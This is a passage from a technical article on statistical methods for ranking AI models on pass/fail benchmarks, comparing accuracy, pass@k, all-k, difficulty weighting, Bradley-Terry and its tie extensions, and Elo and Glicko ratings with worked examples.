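| Erratic | 0.62 | 0.600 | 0.043 | 0.529 |

Erratic has the higher accuracy, but Steady has the higher lower bound, because ten identical results on a question leave less doubt about the underlying chance than six passes and four fails. This extra uncertainty lowers Erratic's bound, but the effect shrinks with more trials. If both models kept the same pass rates over 200 trials, Erratic would lead on both measures, so a user who wants to reward consistency however many trials are run needs a different score.

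### Passing at least once or every time

Repeated trials make it possible to count other things besides the average. One common score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ trials passes. Another, often written pass^k and here called all-k, is the chance that all $k$ trials pass. The estimates from $N$ trials are:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{N-c_m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{all-}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

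Here $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $N$ trials. The fraction in the first formula is the share of those choices that contain only fails, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only passes. With $k = 1$, both scores equal accuracy. For a question that the model passes with probability $p$, the first score, pass@k, estimates $1-(1-p)^k$, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. The second score estimates $p^k$.

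Putting the observed pass rate into these last two expressions gives biased estimates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that this consistently underestimates pass@k. For example, if $p = 0.5$, the chance of at least one pass in two trials is 0.75. The estimate from two observed trials is 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on the number of passes, and averages 0.625. The same method overestimates all-k, averaging 0.375 when the true chance is 0.25.

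Both scores can reverse the accuracy order. The table below includes a weaker version of Erratic that passes every question on exactly five of its ten trials.

| Model | Accuracy | pass@2 | all-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Erratic | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Weaker Erratic | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Erratic has higher accuracy than Steady but scores clearly lower on all-2, which counts a question only if both attempts are correct. Weaker Erratic has lower accuracy than Steady but scores higher on pass@2, which requires only one correct attempt out of two. Steady gains nothing from a second attempt because it always gets the same result on a given question.

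The choice of $k$ can also change the ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three questions. One model passes them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Their average pass rates are 53% and 13%. With 20 attempts per question, the second model's pass@20 is 84% and the first model's is 67%, because the first still almost never passes its hardest question.

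Real models also change rank depending on the metric. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but scored only 17.6% on all-20. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on accuracy and second on all-20. The all-20 scores use the shortcut above, so they are probably too high. For example, GPT-5.2's all-20 score is 11.75%, but it passed all 20 trials on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

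*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both had an accuracy of 29%, but their all-8 scores were 16% and zero, respectively. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had accuracies of 47% and 28%, respectively, but the same all-8 score of 18%.

The scores also differ in how far they spread the models out. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that require a series of calls to other software. The models' pass@5 scores were within seven percentage points of each other, their accuracies within about 20, and their all-5 scores within 44. A wide spread makes models easier to tell apart, but all-5 isn't the right score for every purpose.

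The right score depends on how people will use the model. Accuracy suits someone who sees a single answer. Pass@k is more relevant when a program can test many answers and keep one that works, as is sometimes possible in coding, but it has little value to someone who cannot recognise the correct answer among the failures. All-k suits a task that a model must repeat without error.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, gives similar advice about accuracy and pass@k. It adds that such training can raise accuracy while lowering pass@k, because the model tries fewer unusual approaches. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that a model's pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well it would do after more training.

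Other scores fall between the two extremes. G-Pass@k, which Hariri, Samandar and colleagues include in their comparison, requires at least a chosen share $\tau$ of the $k$ trials to pass. A very small $\tau$ gives pass@k, and $\tau = 1$ gives all-k. A variant, mG-Pass@k, averages the scores for $\tau$ from one half to 1.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend against ranking models by pass@k, partly because it takes more trials to converge to the reference ranking. But that reference ranks models by accuracy over all 80 trials, so the test favours accuracy. The result is good evidence against using pass@k as a substitute for accuracy, but weaker evidence against using it to rank models by their chance of at least one success.

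### Easy questions and hard questions

The main objection to accuracy is that it counts a correct answer to an easy question as much as a correct answer to a hard one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) makes this objection in arguing for item response theory. *RankLLM* (2026) argues that accuracy can underrate models that do comparatively well on difficult questions, and proposes a score that gives more credit for those questions. The small model Qwen2-0.5B benefits from this score because it answered 5.5% of the hard questions correctly, while DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 2.4%.

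The objection that hard questions should count more has some merit, but it doesn't determine how much more, and any particular weighting needs its own justification.

Inverse-difficulty weighting, one of the methods in Scorio, is a simple example. Let $p_m$ be the share of all trials, by all models, that pass question $m$. Each question's weight is proportional to $1/p_m$, and the weights add up to 1:

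$$w_m \propto \frac{1}{p_m}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\frac{c_m}{N}$$

The software keeps $p_m$ slightly away from 0 and 1, so it never divides by zero. In the four-model example, the models pass question 1 on all eight attempts and question 5 on only one. Question 5 therefore counts eight times as much as question 1 and carries 49% of the total weight. The order stays A, B, C, D, but A's score is now 0.63, nearly twice B's 0.33, and 0.24 of A's score comes from its one pass on question 5. If that pass was lucky, the weighting has magnified its effect on A's score. A low pass rate can also mean that the answer key is wrong, in which case the faulty question gets the most weight.

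The formula is hard to justify over its alternatives. For example, weights proportional to $1 - p_m$ would also favour hard questions, but they would give question 5 about 37% of the total weight and question 1 none.

The weights also depend on the model pool. Suppose model A passes only question 1 and model B passes only question 2, so their accuracies are equal. Adding a model C that passes only question 1 makes question 2 look harder, which puts B ahead. If C passes only question 2 instead, A leads, even though A's and B's answers are the same in both cases.

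Methods meant to account for difficulty can favor different models. In the eight-question example, only X passes the three hardest questions, 3, 4 and 5, so inverse-difficulty weighting widens X's lead over Y from 0.75 against 0.63 to 0.82 against 0.45. But the Bradley-Terry model, which *DiagnosticIQ* recommends partly for its handling of difficulty, ranks Y first.

Weighting all questions equally is also a choice, and it gives easy questions most of the weight when a benchmark has many of them. That mix may not match what users need. If the intended mix is known, the questions can be weighted to match it, and accuracy can still be read as a chance of passing. Someone interested mainly in hard questions can report accuracy on those separately, preferably using a definition of "hard" that doesn't depend on the models being ranked.

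## Fitting strengths to wins and losses: the Bradley-Terry model

Accuracy scores each model on its own record. The Bradley-Terry model instead gives every AI model a strength and fits all the strengths together to explain the wins and losses as well as possible. It uses only decisive matches and needs only the win counts $W_{ij}$ from the response table.

### The formula and the Elo scale

Each model $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$. Its chance of winning a decisive match against model $j$ is

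$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}, \qquad \theta_i = \ln \pi_i .$$

A model of strength 3 therefore beats a model of strength 1 in three out of four decisive matches. Only the ratios of the strengths matter, because doubling every strength leaves every probability unchanged. Software usually fixes the scale by making the log-strengths $\theta_i$ average zero.

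The formula makes odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. The model therefore cannot represent A being unusually good against B in particular. A normal distribution could replace the logistic curve, but Ameli and colleagues note that statisticians usually prefer the logistic because it is easier to compute and tends to fit real comparisons better.

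Leaderboards often convert log-strengths to the scale that chess players know:

$$\text{rating}_i = 1500 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i$$

On this scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decisive matches. A number labelled "Elo" may therefore come from a single Bradley-Terry fit to all the results rather than from updating ratings after each match.

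### Finding the strengths

The log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of all the wins:

$$\ell(\pi) = \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}\,\bigl[\ln \pi_i - \ln(\pi_i+\pi_j)\bigr]$$

At its maximum, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Writing $n_{ij} = W_{ij}+W_{ji}$ for the number of decisive matches between two models, the condition is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

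With two models, the ratio of the strengths is simply the ratio of the wins. With three or more, each strength depends on all the others, and a computer has to approach the answer in rounds. Rearranging the condition gives a rule for each round:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

The computer starts with any positive strengths, applies the rule to every model, rescales the strengths and repeats until they stop changing. No round lowers the likelihood, and the strengths converge to the values that maximize it if such finite values exist.

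The eight-question table shows the rule at work. X has 9 wins, Y has 5 and Z has 2. Starting from equal strengths and rescaling so that Z stays at 1, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 3.44 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 4.28 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.49 | 4.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.48 | 4.52 | 1 |
| Final | 4.46 | 4.60 | 1 |

Y overtakes X only in the fourth round, so a program that stopped too early would report the order by accuracy.

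With only three models, algebra confirms the result. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of X and Y, with Z's fixed at 1. The conditions for X and Y are

$$9 = \frac{5a}{a+b} + \frac{8a}{a+1}, \qquad 5 = \frac{5b}{a+b} + \frac{3b}{b+1}.$$

Hariri and colleagues solve the second for $a = 3b^2/(2b+5)$ and substitute it into the first, which leaves

$$2b^3 - 5b^2 - 16b - 15 = 0.$$

The only positive solution is $b \approx 4.60$, which gives $a \approx 4.46$. On the Elo scale, Y has 1590 points, X has 1585 and Z has 1325. Y ranks just above X, even though Y gave five correct answers and X gave six.

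### Why the less accurate model comes first

Y trails X head to head, so its lead must come from their results against Z. The fitted strengths reproduce each model's total wins exactly, but they miss the result of every pair:

| Pair | Actual wins | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 3–2 | 2.46–2.54 |
| X against Z | 6–2 | 6.54–1.46 |
| Y against Z | 3–0 | 2.46–0.54 |

X played 13 decisive matches, and 8 of them were against Z, the weakest model. Y played 8, and 5 of them were against X. The Bradley-Terry model gives more credit for results against strong opponents, so Y's record of 5 wins and 3 losses counts for slightly more than X's 9 wins and 4 losses.

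This correction makes sense in a sports league, where one team may face harder opponents than another. Here, X and Y both faced Z on the same eight questions. Y's opponents look harder only because Y and Z tied on five questions and the method discards ties.

### Why more data doesn't settle it

Accuracy still ranks X first and Bradley-Terry still ranks Y first if the benchmark contains $k$ copies of the eight questions, for every $k$. Each model's accuracy stays the same. Every win count is multiplied by $k$, which multiplies the log-likelihood by $k$, so the same strengths maximize it. Repeating the trials instead of the questions has the same effect.

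The same result holds if new questions are drawn at random instead of copied, with each of the three patterns of passes and fails as likely as its share of the original table. As questions are added, the accuracies approach 6/8, 5/8 and 2/8, and the fitted strengths approach 4.46, 4.60 and 1. More data therefore makes it more likely that accuracy ranks the first model highest and the fitted strengths rank the second highest.

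Hariri and colleagues explain that the two methods estimate different things. A model's accuracy depends only on its own chance of passing, whereas its Bradley-Terry strength depends on how often it passes while each rival fails, and therefore on how its passes overlap with theirs. The two measures may therefore rank the models differently.

### When no finite estimate exists

A finite solution, unique up to scale, exists only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If one group sometimes beats the other but never loses to it, raising all the strengths in the winning group always makes the results more probable. The estimates then grow without limit, and a program that reports finite numbers has stopped partway. If there are no decisive matches between the two groups, the data can't determine the gap between their strengths.

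One result can decide whether this condition holds. In the four-model example, fitting only A and D gives no finite solution, because A wins all five of their decisive matches. With all four models, D beats C once, C beats B once and B beats A once, so no group is unbeaten. The fitted strengths of A, B, C and D are about 70, 17, 2.9 and 1. A's only loss came on the first attempt at question 4. If A had passed that attempt, its estimated strength would be infinite.

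A prior keeps the estimates finite, and a common choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 for each log-strength. With a variance of 1, the fit maximises

$$\ell(\pi) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

For A and D alone, this makes A's strength about 5.1 times D's, which gives A an 84% chance of winning a decisive match. If A had won 50 matches and lost none, its strength would be about 29 times D's.

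The prior also pulls estimates that were already finite closer together, which can change their order. On the eight-question table, the same prior gives strengths of about 3.08 for X, 2.91 for Y and 1 for Z, which puts X back in first place. The prior has less influence as the table is repeated. X still leads with four copies, but Y leads with five or more. Anyone publishing a Bradley-Terry ranking of closely matched models should therefore state the prior used.

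### Adding ties to the model

Two classic extensions give ties a probability of their own. Davidson's model of 1970 has a tie parameter $\nu > 0$ and gives the three possible results these proportions:

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) : \Pr(j \text{ wins}) : \Pr(\text{tie}) \;=\; \pi_i : \pi_j : \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$$

Dividing each term on the right by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. Two equally strong models tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so $\nu = 2$ means half of their matches are ties.

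The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 starts from a judge who cannot see small differences. If the gap between two performances is below a threshold, the judge declares a tie. With a parameter $\kappa \geq 1$ that grows with the threshold, the probabilities are

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\kappa\pi_j}, \qquad \Pr(\text{tie}) = (\kappa^2-1)\,\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)\,\Pr(j \text{ beats } i).$$

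Both models become ordinary Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible ($\nu = 0$ or $\kappa = 1$), and both make ties most likely between AI models of equal strength.

That assumption suits a judge comparing two performances better than it suits a benchmark, where many ties come from very easy or very hard questions. A single tie parameter is too simple even for preference votes. When Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to Chatbot Arena data, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs in a structured way cut these errors about a hundredfold.

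### Half-wins give the order by accuracy

A simpler way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for each side and fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Ameli and colleagues attribute this method to earlier work on Chatbot Arena. On a complete response table, it always ranks the AI models by accuracy, as does Davidson's model, and the same proof covers both.

Every pair has the same number of matches, $MN$. Let $s_i$ be model $i$'s total score, with each tie worth half a win. At the maximum of the likelihood, the expected scores equal the actual ones:

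$$s_i = MN\sum_{j \neq i} g(\theta_i-\theta_j), \qquad g(d) = \frac{e^{d/2}+\nu/2}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

Here $g(d)$ is the expected score from one match against a rival whose log-strength is lower by $d$. It always rises with $d$. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the Bradley-Terry fit with half-wins.

If $\theta_i > \theta_k$, model $i$ has a higher expected score than model $k$ against any third model, and is expected to score more than half the points in their matches with each other. Every pair plays the same number of matches, so $s_i > s_k$. Ranking the models by fitted strength therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total score.

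The total score, in turn, depends on accuracy. A model's share of the points against any rival is $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}(a_i-a_j)$, as shown earlier. Adding these shares over all rivals gives

$$s_i = \frac{MN}{2}\left(L-1+L\,a_i-\sum_{j} a_j\right).$$

Everything in the brackets except $a_i$ is the same for all models, so a model with higher accuracy always has a higher total score and a higher strength. In the eight-question table, X, Y and Z have total scores of 10.5, 9 and 4.5, and half-win strengths of about 2.9, 2.2 and 1.

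The proof requires a finite solution, but the results don't have to follow the fitted formula, so Davidson's model can describe the ties badly and still rank the AI models by accuracy. Using the same normal prior for every AI model doesn't change the order either.

Dropping the ties breaks the proof because the pairs no longer have equal numbers of matches. X then plays Z eight times while Y plays Z only three times, so X's total can be higher even if its strength is lower. Rao-Kupper breaks the proof because its tie probability contains the product of the two win probabilities. Each tie therefore affects the strengths like a full win for both sides, and pairs with many ties get extra weight. Rao-Kupper still ranks X above Y in the eight-question table for any $\kappa > 1$, but its ranking isn't guaranteed to follow accuracy.

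Hariri and colleagues' results with 20 models and 80 trials fit this analysis. Davidson's model reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly on all four mathematics contests, Rao-Kupper on two, and Bradley-Terry without ties on one. Their settings list a tie strength of 1.1 for Rao-Kupper. If the software holds that value fixed, the model predicts ties in at most about 5% of matches, but at least 47% of matches among 20 models must be ties.

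Making the tie model more flexible can undo the agreement with accuracy. If Davidson's model had a separate tie parameter for each pair, each parameter could match that pair's share of ties exactly, whatever the strengths were. Only the decisive matches would then determine the strengths, and the fit would be the same as Bradley-Terry with ties dropped. The choice between the two rankings therefore depends on whether a tie is evidence that two models are close. Of the two versions of Davidson's model, only the one where all pairs share a tie parameter lets five ties between Y and Z narrow the gap between them.

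### Plackett-Luce

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to complete orderings, such as the finishing order of a race. Each competitor takes first place with probability proportional to its strength, second place is decided the same way among those that remain, and so on. A question-trial doesn't give a complete ordering, because it only separates the models that passed from those that failed.

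Hariri and colleagues therefore apply Plackett-Luce to the pairwise win counts. This makes its likelihood the same as Bradley-Terry's, so the two methods differ only in the algorithm that maximises it. They always produced the same ranking in the experiments, but this should not count as agreement between independent methods.

The reduction depends on splitting each question-trial into pairs. Suppose three equally strong models face a question and only one passes. Plackett-Luce applied to the group gives that model a one-in-three chance of coming first. Splitting the result into two separate wins gives the model a probability of $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}$, or one in four, of winning both.

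Another method, which Hariri and colleagues call Bradley-Terry-Luce, compares each model that passed with the whole group that failed. If $F$ is the total strength of the models that failed, each model that passed contributes a factor of

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+F},$$

and the product of these factors is the probability of the result.

This formula uses the number of models that failed together, which the pairwise counts do not record.

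### The case against averages

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) makes the most developed argument for replacing averages with Bradley-Terry. It covers systems that summarise documents, translate text, caption images or hold conversations. Eighteen automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score each system's text by comparing it with a reference text. These scores are graded, so one system can beat another by a little or by a lot.

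A mean of graded scores is sensitive to outliers. Suppose one translation system scores 60 on each of ten texts, while another scores 58 on nine of them and 90 on the tenth. The second has the higher mean, 61.2 against 60, but the first scores higher on nine of the ten texts. Bradley-Terry counts only which system scored higher on each text, so it ranks the first system above the second. Peyrard and colleagues argue that trusting the mean here implies the odd belief that the better system does worse on most of the test.

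They also object that averages ignore pairing. Two systems can have the same set of scores, and so the same mean and median, even if one beats the other on nearly every text. In 2,880 simulated evaluations, Bradley-Terry recovered the true order more reliably than the mean when there were outliers, and more reliably than the median when the test mixed different types of text.

The choice of method also mattered in real evaluations. Peyrard and colleagues reanalysed 296 of them and say in summary that the winner changed with the method in about 30%. In their detailed results, the mean and Bradley-Terry picked different winners in 40% of evaluations, while the mean and the median did so in 18%. The full rankings differed less, with the mean and Bradley-Terry ordering only 9% of all pairs differently. Larger tests reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it, as one would expect if the methods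 measure different things.

None of the 296 evaluations used pass or fail marks, and the outlier argument doesn't apply to such marks. The difference between two models on a question-trial can only be 1, 0 or −1, so no single question can outweigh several others. With two models, Bradley-Terry ranks the one with more wins higher. That is always the one with more correct answers, so the mean and the majority of decided questions give the same ranking.

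The pairing argument also fails for two models. Rearranging which questions each model passes changes how often they tie, but not the difference between their wins and losses. With three or more models, pairing can affect the Bradley-Terry order, as the eight-question table shows, because it changes how many ties the method drops. The argument for graded scores relies on a different mechanism.

Peyrard and colleagues also consider a test with many easy items and a few hard ones. A system that is slightly worse than another on the easy items and much better on the hard ones ranks below it under Bradley-Terry. They argue that if the hard items matter more, the test should contain more of them. Defenders of accuracy can give the same answer to the complaint that it counts easy questions too heavily.

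The case for using Bradley-Terry is stronger when the response table is incomplete. If one model answered only the hard half of a benchmark because running it was expensive, its accuracy isn't comparable with the others', but Bradley-Terry can still compare it with them through matches on the questions they share.

### Bradley-Terry on pass-or-fail benchmarks

Some benchmarks with pass or fail marks already publish such ratings. BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, has published Elo variants that treat each task as a match. A Bradley-Terry fit to such matches always ranks models in the same order as the share of tasks they solve, provided that it counts ties as half-wins and every model attempts every task equally often.

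*DiagnosticIQ* drops ties, so its ratings could in principle give a different order. The accompanying analysis uses 5,180 questions, which would produce about 2.1 million matches among its 29 models. Only 633,252 matches were decisive, so roughly 70% were ties.

Its top three models are Claude Opus 4.6 with 1727 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1698 and GPT-5.4 with 1692. The 29-point gap between Claude and Gemini corresponds to Claude winning about 54% of their decisive matches.

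The ratings follow accuracy closely even though ties were dropped. *DiagnosticIQ* reports a correlation of 0.993 and a rank correlation of 0.997 between the ratings and macro accuracy, the average of the scores for 16 types of equipment, each counted equally. These correlations may describe plain accuracy instead, because the accuracies listed beside the ratings match the plain accuracies on the 5,180 questions. Claude's is listed as 77.4%, for example, while its macro accuracy is 73.6%.

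The top ten entries are in the same order by rating as by listed accuracy, with one exception. Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3% accuracy, ranks just above two entries for OpenAI's o1 with 68.5% and 68.4%, and the three ratings are within three points of each other.

The one large exception is Llama 3.1 405B, which *DiagnosticIQ* ranks 24th by rating and 18th by macro accuracy. However, the paper's table of macro accuracies for 30 models puts Llama 22nd. By that ranking, the gap is only two places, which leaves little for question difficulty to explain.

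*DiagnosticIQ* claims that the ratings handle difficulty "automatically" because a win over a strong model earns more than a win over a weak one. This adjusts for the strength of the opponent but not for the difficulty of the question. As shown earlier, two benchmarks with different mixes of easy and hard questions can have identical win counts, and the models must then get the same Bradley-Terry strengths on both.

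Ignoring difficulty is safe if the answers follow the Rasch model, which gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. When exactly one of two models passes a question, the difficulty cancels out of the odds between them, so dropping ties removes its effect, provided that the models' answers are otherwise independent. But under the Rasch model, the chance of passing each question also rises with ability, so ranking by accuracy approaches the same order as the data grow. Bradley-Terry therefore has no advantage in ordering the models when every model has answered every question. Difficulty may not cancel out if the answers don't follow the Rasch model.

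*DiagnosticIQ* also says that the ratings are more robust than macro accuracy to changes in the mix of questions. Adding questions that every model passes leaves both the ratings and the order by plain accuracy unchanged, since every model gains the same number of passes. Adding questions that only some models pass can change either ranking.

The remaining reason for using the ratings is that they come with a measure of uncertainty. *DiagnosticIQ* drew 500 bootstrap samples of whole questions and refitted the strengths each time. The 95% intervals are 1711 to 1742 for Claude and 1684 to 1714 for Gemini. They overlap from 1711 to 1714, although the accompanying text says they don't. An analyst could also calculate intervals for accuracy from the same samples.

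Even sampling whole questions makes the intervals too narrow here, because software generated the 5,180 questions from 118 maintenance rules written by experts. A model that gets one question from a rule right usually gets the others right too. *DiagnosticIQ* estimates that the questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. When it compared the accuracies of the top two models rule by rule, the difference was well within what chance could produce ($p = 0.51$). It concludes that the ratings rank the leading models but don't reliably separate them.

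## Updating ratings match by match: Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill

The Bradley-Terry model fits all the results at once, whereas a rating system processes matches one at a time. Every AI model starts with the same rating, and each result updates the ratings of the models involved. The best-known system is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. FIFA, football's governing body, uses a version of it to rank national teams. Glicko and TrueSkill are later systems that also track how uncertain each rating is.

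### The Elo update

Before a match between models $i$ and $j$, Elo turns their ratings into an expected score for $i$:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

After the match, the ratings change in proportion to the surprise:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K(S_{ij}-E_{ij}), \qquad r_j \leftarrow r_j - K(S_{ij}-E_{ij})$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a draw. The step size $K$ is the most that one match can move a rating. An upset moves the ratings much more than an expected win does. One model gains what the other loses, so the average rating never changes.

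The expected score is the Bradley-Terry win probability on the Elo scale. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, derives the Elo update as a small step uphill on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, using one match instead of all of them. If $i$ wins, the slope of the log-likelihood of that result with respect to $r_i$ is $\frac{\ln 10}{400}(1-E_{ij})$, which is proportional to the Elo update. This proportionality is exact only for the logistic curve. Elo's 1978 book used the normal distribution, for which it is approximate.

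### The same results in a different order

On question 4 of the four-model example, B passes and A fails on the first trial, and A passes and B fails on the second, so each model wins one match. Suppose that both start at 1500 and $K = 32$, a common value in chess. B's win raises its rating to 1516 and lowers A's to 1484. A now has the lower rating and an expected score of 0.454, so its win in the second match raises its rating by $32 \times 0.546 \approx 17.5$ points.

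| Order of the matches | A after the first | B after the first | A at the end | B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B wins, then A wins | 1484 | 1516 | 1501.5 | 1498.5 |
| A wins, then B wins | 1516 | 1484 | 1498.5 | 1501.5 |

Whoever wins last finishes ahead. This makes some sense for chess players, because a recent win is better evidence of current form than an older one. The order of a benchmark's trials has no such meaning, yet swapping the trial numbers would reverse the ranking here.

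A Bradley-Terry fit avoids the problem because it evaluates every match using the same final strengths, whereas Elo uses the ratings at the time of each match.

The order in which the user lists the models can also affect the ranking, because Scorio's code processes the pairs on each question in that order. Suppose three models, listed as A, B and C, answer one question, and only C fails. With the default settings, A beats C first and rises to 1516, while C falls to 1484. B then beats C too, but gains less because C's rating is now lower, and reaches only 1515.3. A ranks above B even though both answered correctly, and listing B before A would reverse their ranks.

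### The step size as a length of memory

$K$ controls how quickly old results fade. Hariri and colleagues ran Elo on 20 models with $K = 0.05$. At that setting, old results fade over roughly 700 question-trials if ties count as draws. That figure is our calculation from the update rule, shown below, not one of their results.

When two ratings are close, each extra point of lead raises the expected score by $\frac{\ln 10}{1600}$, or about 0.00144. Suppose that model $i$'s rating is too high by $\delta_i$ points. In a match against model $j$, its expected score is too high by $0.00144(\delta_i-\delta_j)$, and the update takes away $K$ times that amount. On one question-trial, model $i$ meets each of its $L-1$ rivals. The errors of all $L$ models add up to zero because the average rating is fixed, so

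$$\sum_{j\neq i}(\delta_i-\delta_j) = L\,\delta_i .$$

One question-trial therefore removes a fraction $KL\ln(10)/1600$ of the error, and the memory, measured in question-trials, is

$$\text{memory} \approx \frac{1600}{K L \ln 10}.$$

With $K = 0.05$ and $L = 20$, this is about 695 question-trials, after which a result has about 37% of its original influence on the ratings.

Each contest has 2,400 question-trials, so the first question-trial has about 3% of the weight of the last. The final 23 of the 80 trials carry about 65% of the total weight. Skipping ties lengthens the memory to at least 1,300 question-trials, since at most 100 of the 190 matches on a question-trial can be decisive. Wide gaps between ratings lengthen it further.

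Scorio's default is $K = 32$, which is 640 times larger. That value suits a chess player who plays a few dozen games a year, but with 20 models, each model plays 19 matches on every question. If ties count as draws, the memory shrinks to about one question-trial. The ranking would then depend mostly on the last few questions of the last trial, not on the thousands of question-trials before them.

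With a very small $K$ and a short stream, such as $K = 0.05$ on a single trial of 30 questions, Elo is close to a count of correct answers that breaks ties in favour of later ones. No rating moves far from 1500, so every expected score stays close to one half. Each win adds about 0.025 points and each loss subtracts about as much. The final ratings therefore follow total wins minus total losses, which gives the same order as accuracy.

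On a long stream of matches, a small $K$ brings the ratings close to a Bradley-Terry fit. The order again matches the order by accuracy if ties count as draws, but it can differ if the software skips them. In the eight-question table, for example, X wins five more matches than it loses and Y wins two more, so X leads at first. If the table is repeated many times, Y ends up about five points ahead, as in the Bradley-Terry fit. With $K = 32$, random swings in the ratings would hide that lead, because a single match between equally rated models moves each rating by 16 points.

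### Ratings that never settle

With a fixed $K$, Elo ratings keep moving however many matches are played. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) treats them as a random process that settles into a steady pattern of fluctuation rather than a single set of values. The paper also shows that if two different sets of ratings are updated with the same match result, and $K$ is small enough, the sets never move further apart. They move closer whenever the gap between the two players differs between the sets, so over many matches the effect of the starting ratings disappears.

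The choice of $K$ is a compromise between fast convergence and low variance. Szczecinski shows that the ratings' convergence time is inversely proportional to $K$, while their variance is proportional to $K$. Slow convergence is a practical problem in sport. In six years of FIFA's rankings, most national teams' ratings had not converged.

To estimate the noise roughly, suppose that 20 equally good models each pass half of their question-trials on a benchmark independently. If ties count as draws, the update rule implies that a rating fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points at $K = 0.05$ and more than 100 points at $K = 32$. Among closely matched models, one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to about 3.5 rating points. Even at $K = 0.05$, the error in a rating is therefore equivalent to about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, whereas the error in accuracy measured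 directly over the 2,400 question-trials of a contest is about 1.0 percentage point.

Averaging a player's ratings over time reduces the noise. According to *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024), the average approaches the player's true strength if it leaves out the early period, when ratings are still moving away from their starting values. The proof uses a version of Elo that, unlike ordinary Elo, limits how large ratings can become.

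Another remedy is to shuffle the matches many times and average the final ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) recommends at least 100 shuffles for language models, whose abilities are fixed, unlike those of chess players. The researchers simulated 1,000 matches between two models, reordered the same results and compared values of $K$ from 1 to 64. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of matches, but when it won only slightly more than half, a single ordering often ranked the models wrongly, especially with a large $K$.

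Shuffling the matches removes only the effect of their order. In simulations with three models, Boubdir and colleagues still found two closely matched models ranked in the wrong order after 100 shuffles in two of four scenarios with $K = 1$. The better model of each close pair had a 51% chance of winning a match. Over 1,000 matches, that model has about a one in four chance of losing more matches than it wins, and reordering the matches doesn't change those results.

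When $K$ is small and there are many matches, the average of the Elo ratings over many shuffles of the match order approximates the Bradley-Terry fit. Anyone who has all the results can compute that fit directly, without choosing $K$ or an order.

### Glicko and the rating deviation

An Elo rating doesn't show how many matches it is based on. Glicko, which Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, adds a rating deviation (RD), a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty in the estimate of a player's strength. Ratings with a larger RD change more in response to results, so a new player's rating moves a lot and an established player's moves little.

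Glicko updates the ratings in batches called rating periods. In chess, a period might be a tournament. Scorio treats each question-trial as one period that contains all the matches on it. With $q = \ln(10)/400$, Glicko first discounts results against opponents whose own strength is uncertain:

$$g(\text{RD}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3q^2\,\text{RD}^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-q\,(r_i-r_j)\,g(\text{RD}_j)\right]}$$

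The factor $g$ is 1 for an opponent of known strength and falls towards 0 as the opponent's RD grows. The new deviation and rating are

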